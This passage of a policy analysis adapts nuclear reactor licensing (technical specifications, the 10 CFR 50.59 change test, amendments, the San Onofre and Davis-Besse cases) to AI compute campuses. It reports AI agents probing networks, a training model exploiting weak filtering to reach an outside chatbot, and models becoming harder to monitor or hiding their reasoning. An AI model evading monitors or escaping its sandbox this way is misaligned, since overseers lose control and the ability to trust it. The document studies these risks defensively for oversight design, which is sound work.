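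OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20 percent to the computation it monitors. If half the example campus's accelerators ran monitored agents, monitoring would need another 50,000 accelerators, or a whole hall. A company short of chips would be tempted to cut back on monitoring, which is a good reason to put monitoring coverage in the license.

The network limit uses two barriers in case one fails, just as a reactor has two generators. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and regularly has its strongest models try to break out. But a training cluster still needs some outside connections to operate, so the license has to limit what passes through them.

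The limit on copying weights covers a slower kind of failure. Someone could copy them over several weeks without exceeding the rate cap, so the list of authorized people and machines matters as much as the cap.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that generally require evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. A license would have to specify the exact interval between evaluations. At the speed assumed for the example campus, ten halls would take about 23 days to do 10^27 operations, but one hall would take 231. The 30-day limit prevents a small run from going most of a year without an evaluation.

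The agency would also need an equivalent of the safety limit for events that should never happen, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission or an unauthorized copy of the weights leaving the campus. After such an event, the run should stay stopped until the agency approves a restart.

### A monitoring outage in the middle of a run

Suppose a developer is using five halls for reinforcement learning, with 20,000 agents that each take one action every ten seconds. At 2:10 a.m. a faulty update disables the screening software but not the log. An alarm goes off at 2:15, and the developer blocks all tool use at 2:30, just inside the deadline. By then the agents have taken 2.4 million unscreened actions.

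Engineers undo the update by 5:00. They then run recordings of known attacks through the monitor to confirm that it catches them, much as reactor staff test a generator after repairing it. By 7:30 the software has screened the backlog and found nothing serious, and the run resumes.

The five halls have been idle for five hours. At the earlier figure of $115 million a month for an idle hall, that costs about $3.9 million, or nearly $800,000 an hour. The license settles in advance whether the risk justifies the expense, so that the person on call does not have to decide at 2:20 in the morning.

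If the backlog shows that an agent probed the network at 2:25, the developer has to handle an attempted escape as well as a software fault. It has to keep the run paused, check the network barriers, and find out whether training has already rewarded the behavior. If so, it may need to return to a version of the model saved before 2:10. It also has to trace anything else that used the agents' output, such as training data for another model.

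A 72-hour deadline like the generator's would have let the agents take more than 500 million unscreened actions. Short deadlines are also easier to justify at a compute facility than at a reactor, because shutting down a reactor disturbs the plant and carries some risk. The NRC trimmed the specifications partly to reduce such disturbances. A developer can usually pause a training run and save the model with almost no risk.

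OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If they do, stopping every agent during an outage could switch off the campus's own defenses. The NRC's rule for fuel reprocessing plants waives the shutdown requirement when stopping would further reduce the margin of safety, and an AI license would need similar wording for defensive agents.

An incident at OpenAI shows why the automatic stop itself needs testing. On September 20, 2026, a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned on a blog. It exploited weak filtering in the service that looks up internet addresses to query an outside chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically as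 expected, which caused confusion, and it continued for about two and a half hours.

Under OpenAI's later guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. That rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because somebody began reviewing the alert almost immediately. A license should require a run to pause unless someone resolves the alert by the deadline. It should also require regular tests of the automatic stop on a live run.

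OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on October 1, after adding two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. The company itself decided that these blocks were enough. Under a license with a safety limit like the one described above, the agency would have made that decision.

### What takes the place of accident analysis

A reactor's pressure limits come from measurements and tests. Engineers know the normal pressure, the pressure at which the plant automatically shuts down, and the safety limit. Builders test the cooling system at about 3,107 pounds per square inch before it first operates. An operator who sees 2,300 on the gauge therefore knows how much margin is left.

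For AI, the closest thing to an accident analysis is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Britain's standard nuclear site license requires the operator to write a safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify the necessary limits in that safety case. An AI license could include the same requirement.

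OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

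The guidelines are fairly specific, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists several of them. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, and stop automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide it. They would also track whether models recognize when they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further work. Several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a license would need separate limits for models in use.

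A drafter could put most of this straight into the administrative controls and surveillance requirements, but it would not supply a margin. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested in 2024 that the ideal safety case would put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it published only sketches of the possible arguments.

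The most promising measurable quantity is monitorability, which OpenAI defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, reports that the company's models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It proposes shared capability thresholds for the industry, with the criteria for passing the first one focused on monitorability.

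A license could set a minimum detection rate for the monitor. If a developer plants 300 examples of bad behavior in its logs and the monitor catches all of them, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of such cases. If agents misbehaved in those ways 1,000 times a month, the monitor could still miss up to about ten.

The calculation holds only for misbehavior similar to the examples. If a new version of the model stops writing down its plans, the monitor could suddenly start missing most cases, and the log of screened actions would look the same as before. The developer would have to repeat the test for each saved version, and even that may not be enough if the model can recognize tests.

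Reactor limits can fail in a similar way. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The plant's measured leakage from unknown sources had stayed well below the limit of one gallon a minute. Engineers could measure the hole afterwards and calculate how close the lining had come to bursting, but a developer that finds its model has been hiding its plans cannot make a comparable calculation.

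OpenAI wants to define the capability thresholds using perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A perplexity threshold would work somewhat like the limit on a reactor's power, since the agency could use it to determine which requirements apply but not whether the safeguards work.

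The measure has problems even for that purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they were measured on the company's internal code. An agency would need its own test text, kept secret so that nobody could train on it.

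For now, limits on equipment have better support than limits on models. An agency can test whether a network barrier blocks traffic or whether a log is complete without understanding how the model works. The drafter should write those limits first and treat any numerical limit on monitorability as provisional.

### Event reports and inspectors

An owner must generally telephone the NRC within four hours of starting a shutdown that the specifications require, and send a written report within 60 days. The written reports also cover problems that could have stopped safety equipment from working, even if no accident followed. Other owners can read the reports and look for the same fault in their own plants.

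An AI agency would probably want the first report just as quickly. It should also be told when a barrier stops an AI agent from doing something unauthorized, which Thezvi argues should count as an incident. This seems right, because blocked attempts are the best early evidence of what a model might do if a barrier failed. The agency would have to send the technical details to other developers privately before publishing them, since a report on a security flaw could help someone exploit the flaw.

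The NRC also normally assigns at least two of its own employees to each operating plant as resident inspectors. They work there full time and have about the same access as regular plant employees, and the owner's staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector is coming. The NRC limits how long inspectors can stay at one plant to keep them from growing too close to its staff. The inspectors check the control room records against the limiting conditions, but more senior NRC officials decide whether to order a shutdown.

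In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working inside a company could see what matters most here, such as ignored alerts and disabled monitors.

The evaluators would lack some of a resident inspector's protections, because a pledge gives them no legal right of access and the company can withdraw it. A resident inspector can look at last month's records without asking anyone, whereas OpenAI set the dates for the Hugging Face investigators.

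Evaluators have skills that an agency would struggle to hire. On October 23, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Finding them requires knowing how to attack a research cluster, which is a different skill from checking whether a company has followed its procedures.

An AI agency could use both its own inspectors and outside evaluators. The inspectors would check the limits and read the logs, and the evaluators would run difficult technical tests. The agency would choose and pay the evaluators and recover the cost from the developer through license fees. The evaluators would report to the agency and the developer at the same time.

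Resident inspectors can miss serious damage. The NRC had them at Davis-Besse while the acid was eating into the lid, and the damage went unnoticed partly because people rarely looked there. An AI agency would also have to decide where to place its inspectors. At the example campus they could check the network barriers, the meters and the record of who entered the halls, but the developer's monitoring team may work in another city. Most of the inspectors should be with that team.

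## Deciding which changes need prior approval

A license describes a facility as it was when the agency approved it. Reactor owners then spend decades replacing pumps, rewriting procedures and redoing calculations, and the NRC could not review every change in advance. A rule that dates from 1962, 10 CFR 50.59, gives owners a test they apply themselves to decide which changes they may make without prior approval. If a change fails the test, the owner needs a license amendment, which the NRC must approve before the owner makes the change.

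Under the rule, owners do about 475 preliminary checks and five full evaluations per reactor each year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014). The example campus would change much faster than a reactor, so its license would depend even more on a test like this.

### How the reactor test works

The owner's engineers must first satisfy themselves that a change is safe and will work. The 50.59 process then determines only whether the NRC has to review the change before the owner makes it. *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (NEI 96-07, 2000), written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, divides the process into three steps. The NRC endorsed the final version in November 2000.

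The owner first checks whether 50.59 applies. Changes to security plans, emergency plans and quality assurance programs have their own rules, as does routine maintenance. A change that would alter the technical specifications needs a license amendment regardless of the rest of the test.

The second step is screening. The owner asks whether the change affects a function described in the safety analysis report, how plant staff carry out that function, or the analysis showing that it will work. Suppose the accident analysis assumes that a valve closes in 10 seconds. Replacing the valve's label needs no further evaluation, but fitting a motor that takes 15 seconds to close it does. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual for inspectors, explains that a change to a component the report doesn't mention still needs evaluation if it could harm a function the report describes.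 The owner must also screen any test that would run equipment outside the ranges the report assumes.

The third step is the full evaluation, which applies the eight criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*. In plain words, the owner needs prior approval if the change would:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident covered by the report happens;
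2. cause more than a minimal increase in the chance that important safety equipment malfunctions;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident covered by the report;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an equipment malfunction;
5. make possible a type of accident the report does not cover;
6. make possible an equipment malfunction with a different result from those the report covers;
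7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, which are the fuel's metal casing, the cooling system and the containment building;
8. depart from a method of calculation on which the safety analysis relies.

"Consequences" in the third and fourth criteria means radiation dose. Under the eighth criterion, an owner may adjust part of a method without prior approval if the results are essentially the same or conservative, but may switch to a different method only if the NRC has already approved that method for the intended use.

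The owner must write down why a change did not need an amendment and send the NRC a short summary of the change at least every 24 months. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the license ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. Under the industry guidance, these requirements cover full evaluations but not changes that screened out. With 475 screenings and five evaluations a year, about 99 percent of the owner's decisions never appear in a report to the NRC.

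### What counts as a minimal increase

Before 1999, reactor owners needed prior approval for any change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident, even slightly. In 1996 it became clear that the NRC and the industry interpreted this rule differently. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, owners had dropped some beneficial changes rather than seek a license amendment. The 1999 revision allowed minimal increases without prior approval, and NEI 96-07 explains how to judge whether an increase is minimal.

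Owners can usually assess accident frequency using engineering judgment. If the uncertainties are too large for anyone to reasonably conclude that the frequency has risen, the owner can treat it as unchanged. An owner that calculates the frequency can proceed without approval if it rises by no more than 10 percent or stays below one in a million per year. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year, that figure could rise to 0.055. The guidance is looser for equipment malfunctions, where an owner needs approval if the calculated likelihood more than doubles.

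Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 96-07, Appendix C* (2011), a draft supplement for newer plants, an owner may make a change without NRC review if it raises an accident's calculated dose by no more than 10 percent of the remaining margin, which is the difference between the current calculated dose and the legal limit. In an invented example where the limit is 25 units and the calculated dose is 15, one change may raise the dose to 16. The next may add only 0.9, because the margin has shrunk to 9. After seven changes of the largest permitted size, the owner would have used more than half of the original margin without review. For many accidents the NRC also has a guideline below the legal limit, which would stop the process sooner. The 10 percent is a convention that the NRC staff and the industry agreed on, and nobody derived it from an accident study.

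### The San Onofre steam generators

San Onofre was a nuclear plant on the California coast, run by the utility Southern California Edison. Its second and third reactors each had two steam generators, large heat exchangers in which hot, radioactive water from the reactor flowed through thousands of thin tubes and boiled the clean water around them. A broken tube could let radioactive material into the steam.

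By the early 2000s the original generators were wearing out. Edison hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build replacements, in a project expected to cost about $680 million. In June 2006 it told the NRC that it would install them under 50.59. The new generators had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and redesigned bars to stop the tubes vibrating. Edison sought amendments only where the technical specifications had to change, for example in the rules on inspecting and repairing tubes.

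Edison's screening found three matters that needed a full evaluation, all changes in methods of calculation. The evaluation marked the first seven criteria "N/A" and answered no to the eighth. In August and September 2009, a three-person NRC team examined the package for the second reactor as one of 35 items in a routine inspection. The inspector assigned to the package was on roughly his second inspection of this type and remembered spending two or three days on it. The team found no problems, and the new generators were installed during 2010 and early 2011.

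On January 31, 2012, after 11 months of operation, a tube in the third reactor leaked. Edison shut the reactor down and estimated that the release had given a member of the public 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit. Inspectors then found that more than 100 tubes had been rubbing against their neighbors, and eight failed pressure tests. A design error had made conditions inside the generators harsher than expected, and the flowing steam and water shook the tubes. The second reactor, already shut for refueling, had two tubes with the same kind of wear.

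Edison proposed to run the second reactor at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days and then inspect the tubes again. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's process for deciding on a restart amounted to a license amendment. The Commission later vacated that ruling. On June 7, 2013, Edison announced that it would close both reactors for good.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General reported in October 2014 that the agency had missed an opportunity in 2009. The office found at least 14 changes in methods of evaluation that Edison's screening did not list. After the leak, a special inspection team looked at whether Edison had needed an amendment but never recorded an overall answer. Officials disagreed on the answer. A former deputy head of the regional office thought Edison should have requested an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design.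 The acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he could not tell because of gaps in the record.

Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), three senior NRC officials, defended the rule in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*. They argued that 50.59 was never a check on whether a design is sound. Other rules require the owner to verify the design first, and the NRC had cited Edison for breaking them. The officials called the 50.59 paperwork problems "tangential" to the technical cause, and kept the rule while planning more training and clearer guidance.

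A perfect 50.59 evaluation would probably not have found the vibration, since Edison did not know about it. A license amendment would have brought in NRC specialists before installation, and they might have questioned the calculations, though nobody can now show whether they would have found the error. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, while six had first obtained an amendment. Edison was following normal practice, so the case is weak evidence that the rule often fails.

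It is better evidence of how the rule fails. All the answers come from the owner's understanding of its own design, so an error in that understanding goes undetected at every question. Omissions happen mostly at the screening stage, which leaves the fewest records. Inspectors have also applied the rule's wording loosely, excusing one change of method because the NRC had approved the method for "similar" uses elsewhere, although the rule requires approval for the intended use.

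The safety analysis report can also go out of date. Regional staff noticed that 25 years of changes to San Onofre's steam generators were missing from the plant's report or did not match the original. The NRC is supposed to review each updated report within 90 days, but when the inspector general checked 21 recent updates, the staff had reviewed only five in that time and had taken more than a year on nine. An owner that compares a change with an outdated description can answer every question honestly and still reach the wrong conclusion about whether the change needs approval.

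### The 2026 alternatives

The July 2026 proposal to revise the NRC's licensing rules would keep the eight criteria but add new ways to meet three of them. For the first two, an owner could show that an increase was minimal by using its probabilistic risk assessment to calculate the change in how often the core would be damaged and how often a large release would happen early in an accident. The NRC would need to have accepted the risk model in an earlier application, and the model would have to cover the change completely. The owner would also have to preserve safety margins and layers of protection. The other six criteria would still apply, and owners could keep using engineering judgment.

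The second part would loosen the eighth criterion. An owner could change its methods of analysis without prior approval if it followed an NRC-approved program for "verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification". The owner would check that its software solves the equations correctly, compare the results with measurements, and estimate how far off the results could be. The NRC argues that computers and data have improved so much since 1999 that the present rule discourages owners from using better tools. It would approve a program separately for each method, since no single procedure suits every kind of reactor.

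A validation program targets the kind of error that ruined San Onofre's steam generators, because it requires engineers to compare a model with the behavior of real tubes in steam. But the owner would choose which models to validate and could omit the faulty one. A risk calculation would have helped less because it could not include a vibration that nobody had predicted.

Some new reactors need a different test. In June 2026 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which endorses an industry method for plants whose licenses rest largely on a probabilistic risk assessment. According to the Federal Register notice, the 50.59 criteria reflect an older way of justifying a plant and may not readily fit these reactors. The guide does not change the law, so an owner that wants to use the method must still request an exemption and propose a license condition.

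Part 53, the newest licensing route, has its own tests for which changes need prior approval. In the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, these include whether a change would create a new design-basis accident, weaken the layers of protection more than minimally, or downgrade a piece of safety-related equipment. These three tests are easier to adapt for AI than the first criterion of 50.59 because they don't require the owner to calculate a frequency.

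### A change test for compute facilities

The test for whether a change needs prior approval should match the argument that justified the license. For a compute facility that argument is the safety case, which must first be specific enough to compare a change against. It should state the largest training run it covers, the maximum number of agents that may run at once, the tools they may use, the computing capacity of each hall, the connections between halls, and where the weights are stored. If it did not state a maximum number of agents, a developer could run ten times as many and truthfully report that nothing in the safety case had changed.

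The operator and the developer would each assess changes to whatever their own licenses cover. Both would have to sign off on a change by one that affected the other's safeguards, such as new equipment in a network barrier that the developer relies on.

The first two steps can stay much as they are at a reactor. A change to an operating limit needs approval. The license holder screens any other change by asking whether it affects a safeguard or a stated number in the safety case. If it does, the holder answers six questions and must get approval before making the change if any answer is yes.

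| Question | Reactor criteria it replaces | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could the change make a safeguard more likely to fail? | 2 | Test the safeguard before and after |
| 2. If a safeguard failed, could more go wrong before someone stopped it? | 3 and 4 | Count the exposed copies of the weights, or the unscreened actions; allow a tenth of the remaining margin |
| 3. Could one fault now disable two safeguards, or spread somewhere it could not reach before? | 5 and 6 | Trace the connections and shared software |
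| 4. Would it exceed or alter a number assumed in the safety case? | 7 | Compare the two |
| 5. Would it alter how the developer tests its models or its monitors? | 8 | Run the old and new methods on the same model |
| 6. Could it make a theft, an escape or a dangerous training result more likely? | 1 | Often has no answer |

A report every 24 months would be too slow for a facility whose chips last four years. The holder should log every change as it happens, including those that screening exempts from full evaluation, and send the agency a monthly summary. Much of this could be automatic. Software can collect the settings of servers and network equipment and compare them with the approved ones overnight. Reactor inspectors have no equivalent way to find a pump change that an engineer forgot to record.

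### Six changes at the example campus

| Change | Who makes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing chips with the same model | Operator | No approval |
| New chip generation | Operator | Approval for the first hall, then tests |
| Firmware update | Operator or developer | Usually no approval |
| New network link between halls | Operator | Approval |
| Ten times as many agents | Developer | Approval |
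| Training run several times larger than any before | Developer | Approval before it passes the previous largest size |

**Replacing chips like for like** should screen out. The campus replaces about 125,000 accelerators a year, and screening each replacement separately would mean more than 260 times as many screenings as a reactor does in a year. One written procedure can cover all the replacements. Staff would check each chip's model and software version on arrival and wipe any storage drives before old servers leave. An accelerator's memory loses its contents without power, but a drive in the same server may hold a copy of the weights.

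**A new chip generation** can look like a like-for-like replacement, because the new chips go into the same halls and draw the same total power. Suppose each new chip does four times as many operations a second and uses 4 kilowatts, twice as much as an old one. A 100-megawatt hall would hold 25,000 of them and do twice as much computing as before, finishing a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days instead of 23. The hall's power readings would be the same. San Onofre's replacement steam generators also looked like the old ones from the outside.

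Question 4 applies to this change if the safety case states computing capacity rather than megawatts alone. The new chips also come with new software and network equipment, so the operator would have to retest the barriers under question 1. The agency could approve the change once, for the first hall, and let the other nine convert if they pass the same tests.

A firmware update changes the low-level software stored in a device. An update to an accelerator may affect no safeguard, but an update to a firewall, or to the controllers that let staff manage servers remotely, could open a network path out of the data hall. But many updates close security holes that attackers already know about, and waiting a month for approval could be more dangerous than installing a bad update.

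The license could allow the operator to go ahead if it confirms that the update comes from the manufacturer, tests it on isolated equipment and updates one of the two network barriers at a time. If both barriers use the same firmware, a single bad update could disable both, so the answer to question 3 is yes. Using barriers from different manufacturers would avoid this and let the operator install patches faster. Developers need a similar rule for their monitoring software because a faulty update can switch it off even if nobody changes a safety setting.

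**A new network link between halls** may be a single cable installed in an afternoon, but it fails question 3 because agents or an intruder in one hall could now reach the other. Reactor designers keep redundant safety systems separate for a similar reason. The link would need approval unless the safety case already treated the two halls as one network. The developer would also have to sign off, since its monitors may not cover traffic between the halls. If a second customer rents the other hall, the link could also expose one company's weights to the other.

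A developer might be able to run ten times as many agents without new equipment, by changing a number in a settings file. In the monitoring outage described earlier, the developer had 15 minutes to block the tools of 20,000 agents, which would take 1.8 million unscreened actions in that time. With 200,000 agents, the figure would be 18 million.

Suppose the safety case also argues that the developer can check up to 3 million unscreened actions within the 12 hours the license allows, which leaves a margin of 1.2 million. Under question 2, the developer could use a tenth of that margin, or 120,000 actions, enough for about 1,300 more agents. An increase to 200,000 agents clearly needs approval. The developer could stay under 3 million actions by blocking tools within two and a half minutes, but the agency should see the developer block them that quickly before relying on it.

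A count of agents' actions is a workable stand-in for a radiation dose, but it treats all actions as equally dangerous, and one stolen password could matter more than a million harmless searches. The count also doesn't measure what agents could do by cooperating. The Hugging Face break-in involved about 1,200 agents on one message board, and nobody knows whether 200,000 would be better at finding a way out or would only hinder one another.

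**A run several times larger than any before** resembles the tests and experiments in the title of the NRC's rule. The equipment may be unchanged, but the developer would be using it outside the range that anyone has analyzed, so the run fails question 4. If the largest earlier run took 10^27 operations and the new one takes 5 × 10^27, the new run would last about 116 days using the whole campus at the original chip speed.

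The developer could start the run without approval. For the first 23 days the run is no larger than the previous one, and the agency could use that time to review the plan if the developer had filed it early enough. At 10^27 operations the developer would pause, test a saved version of the model, and continue only with approval. Because this rule is based on size, it could miss the effect of better training methods. These could make the model more capable than its predecessor well before the pause, so the tests every 30 days would still have to continue.

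### Where there is no accident frequency

Question 6 is the hardest because nobody has a baseline for it. A reactor owner can compare 0.05 losses of power a year with 0.055, a 10 percent increase. If agents had escaped from a developer's test network twice in the past year, that record would be consistent with an underlying rate of anything from about one escape every four years to seven a year. To distinguish a 10 percent increase from chance by the usual statistical standards, the developer would need records of roughly 1,600 escapes before the change and a similar period of observation after it.

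Reactor owners can estimate accident risk without waiting for accidents, because probabilistic risk assessment lets them work from equipment failure rates. An AI developer could do the same for firewalls and logging software. But it has no comparable figure for how often a model will look for a way around its restrictions, and any figure it collected would describe the previous model rather than the one in training.

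The NRC's own wording would be dangerous here. Under NEI 96-07, an owner can treat an accident's frequency as unchanged if the uncertainties are too large to show an increase. This exempts trivial changes at a reactor, but at the campus it would exempt almost everything from prior approval, including the tenfold rise in agents. Requiring approval whenever there is any uncertainty would send every patch to the agency.

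For theft, the nuclear rule on security plans is a better model than 50.59. It lets owners change a reactor's security plan without approval if the change does not make the plan less effective. This test does not require an estimate of how often anyone will attack. An operator could apply it by hiring people to attack the barriers before and after the change.

For models that act on their own or gain dangerous abilities during training, the most practical rule is to let the developer answer no to question 6 as long as it stays within the ranges in the safety case and the latest tests. Outside those ranges, it would need the agency's approval. The agency would not know the frequency either, so it would have to judge whether to refuse the change or allow it in stages with closer monitoring. Setting the ranges would also take judgment. A developer that has run 20,000 agents without a serious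 incident has some evidence that 20,000 is tolerable, but it cannot calculate how much worse 25,000 would be.

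## Amending the license and imposing new requirements

The NRC can change a reactor license after issuing it, either at the owner's request or on its own initiative. It handles owners' requests routinely, but usually has to meet a strict standard before it can impose a change. An AI agency would need to handle requests and impose changes far more often.

### How an owner amends a license

The owner files an application describing the change and the reasons for it, and sends a copy to the state where the plant stands. The state can comment but cannot veto or delay the change. The NRC publishes a notice, normally allows 30 days for comments, and offers the chance to request a hearing.

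With the application, the owner must assess the change against three criteria in eCFR's *Issuance of amendment*: whether it would significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident already evaluated, make a new or different kind of accident possible, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. If the NRC agrees that the change would do none of these, it makes a finding of "no significant hazards consideration". The amendment can then take effect as soon as the NRC issues it, and any requested hearing can be held afterwards. If the change would do any of them, the NRC must hold a requested hearing first.

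This test is looser than the 50.59 test, which requires prior approval for anything "more than minimal". A change can therefore be big enough to need an amendment and still take effect before a hearing.

The procedure grew out of a dispute over Three Mile Island. In June 1980 the NRC let the plant's owner vent radioactive krypton gas from the building around the damaged reactor. Steven Sholly, who lived nearby, and others had asked for a hearing, but the NRC went ahead without one because it had found no significant hazards. The venting was over by mid-July. That November, in *Sholly v. NRC*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency should have held the hearing first. Congress overrode the ruling in a law signed on January 4, 1983. According to an NRC notice, the law lets an amendment take effect while a hearing request is pending if the agency finds no significant hazards.

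The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had objected to the three questions when the agency proposed them in 1980. According to an NRC summary of the comments, the group argued that they mixed up deciding when to hold a hearing with deciding whether the change was safe. The objection seems partly right. Staff who are ready to approve a change are unlikely to describe it as significantly hazardous, and hearings before an amendment takes effect are rare.

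Outside review is also shrinking. According to The Vanguard USA, the November 2026 rule on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drops the language that allowed the NRC to refer amendments to the committee, although the Commission could still request a particular review.

### The Oconee amendments

Oconee is a three-reactor plant in South Carolina. Neutrons from a reactor's core slowly make the surrounding steel vessel more brittle, and a brittle vessel can crack if the pressure is high while the steel is cool. Oconee's technical specifications therefore include curves showing the highest pressure allowed at each temperature while the plant heats up or cools down. Because the steel keeps getting more brittle, each set of curves is valid for only a limited amount of operation.

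PRIA's *Nuclear Plants Get Minor Paperwork Tweaks* (2026), a summary of the NRC notice of June 23, reports that the agency issued amendments with new curves for all three reactors. The curves are valid through 72 effective full power years, the equivalent of 72 years at full output. A reactor that averages 90 percent of full output reaches that point after 80 years.

Oconee's owner could not make this change under 50.59, because the curves are part of the license. But the three questions are fairly easy to answer for a change like this. If the owner recalculates the curves for more brittle steel and keeps the margins that NRC rules require, the chance of a crack should not rise significantly.

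The limit on the curves' validity is a useful idea for AI because it depends on how much the owner has used the reactor. The owner has to return to the NRC when that use reaches the end of what the evidence supports.

### Urgent changes, templates and exemptions

The NRC has two faster routes for amendments that raise no significant hazards, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule. In an emergency, when delay would shut the plant, cut its power or keep it from restarting, the agency can skip prior notice and comment. In exigent circumstances, which are urgent but leave some time, it gives at least two weeks' notice in the Federal Register or uses local media to reach people near the plant. The owner must explain why it could not have applied sooner, and the NRC can refuse the faster route to an owner that caused the emergency by filing late.

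Such a safeguard would matter at the example campus because five idle halls cost nearly $800,000 an hour, so the developer would see almost any delay as an emergency.

Many amendments follow a template. An industry group called the Technical Specifications Task Force drafts a change to the standard specifications, the NRC reviews it once, and each owner then applies to adopt it. Many owners got permission to calculate their own repair deadlines this way. Under the new hearing rules, amendments based on an approved template go on the fastest track, according to National Law Review. An AI agency could use templates for changes that many campuses will want, such as moving to a new type of firewall, though the first applicant would wait longest.

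Unlike an amendment, which changes a plant's license, an exemption excuses the plant from a regulation. The owner must show that the exemption is lawful, creates no undue risk and is consistent with national security. The owner must also show special circumstances, for example that applying the regulation to this plant would not serve the regulation's purpose.

Some changes at Vogtle needed both an amendment and an exemption. When Southern Nuclear, which runs the plant, wanted to alter the list of required inspections and tests, it had to request an amendment because the list was in the license and an exemption because the list was also part of the certified design. The NRC now concludes that the exemption review added nothing to safety, and its July 2026 proposal would drop it. The proposal would also let owners seek approval for alternatives to any part of the NRC's rule on engineering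 codes. Departing from some parts of that rule now requires an exemption. The owner would have to show that the alternative was good enough, or that following the code would cause hardship without a matching gain in safety.

The first AI rules will probably fit some facilities badly, so the agency will need the power to grant exemptions, as the NRC can. It should publish its reasons for each exemption, so that rules needing frequent exemptions can be identified and rewritten.

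### How many amendments, and how long they take

The NRC handles several hundred amendment requests a year for fewer than 100 operating reactors. It has long aimed to finish 95 percent of its licensing work for those reactors within a year and all of it within two. Plants under construction need more changes. The NRC approved nearly 200 amendments while Southern Nuclear was building the two newest Vogtle reactors, about one every three weeks.

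Suppose the operator and the developer at the example campus together filed two requests a month, for changes such as new network links and larger training runs. If each review took a year, 24 would be pending, many for equipment or models the companies no longer wanted. If each took a month, two would be pending. One-month reviews would be about twelve times as fast as the NRC's target, which is realistic only if the six-question test keeps small changes out of the queue and templates cover common requests.

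The finding of no significant hazards would not work well for AI. Its first question depends on the probability of an accident, which nobody can estimate for an escape by AI agents. A better test would be whether the change can be undone. The NRC's rule already requires the Commission to be "particularly sensitive" to amendments with irreversible consequences, such as a significant increase in radioactive emissions. The release of krypton in the *Sholly* case was irreversible because nobody could recover the gas.

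At the campus, an amendment allowing a new cable between halls could take effect before a hearing if the cable gave no new people or machines access to the weights, because the operator can disconnect it later. Permission to send weights to a second company's data center should wait for the hearing, because a copy stolen in the meantime could not be recovered. A larger training run falls in between. The developer can stop the run and delete the model, but that reverses the change only if no copy has left the campus and no agent has done any damage.

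### The backfit rule

A backfit is a new requirement that the NRC imposes on a plant it has already approved. eCFR's *Backfitting* defines it to include changes to equipment, design, procedures and the owner's organization. The change may come from a new regulation or from NRC staff interpreting an old one differently.

The NRC can normally require a backfit only if a written analysis shows that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in the overall protection of the public or of national security, and that this increase would justify the direct and indirect costs at the plant concerned. The analysis may also consider lost operating time, workers' radiation exposure, added plant complexity and the NRC's workload.

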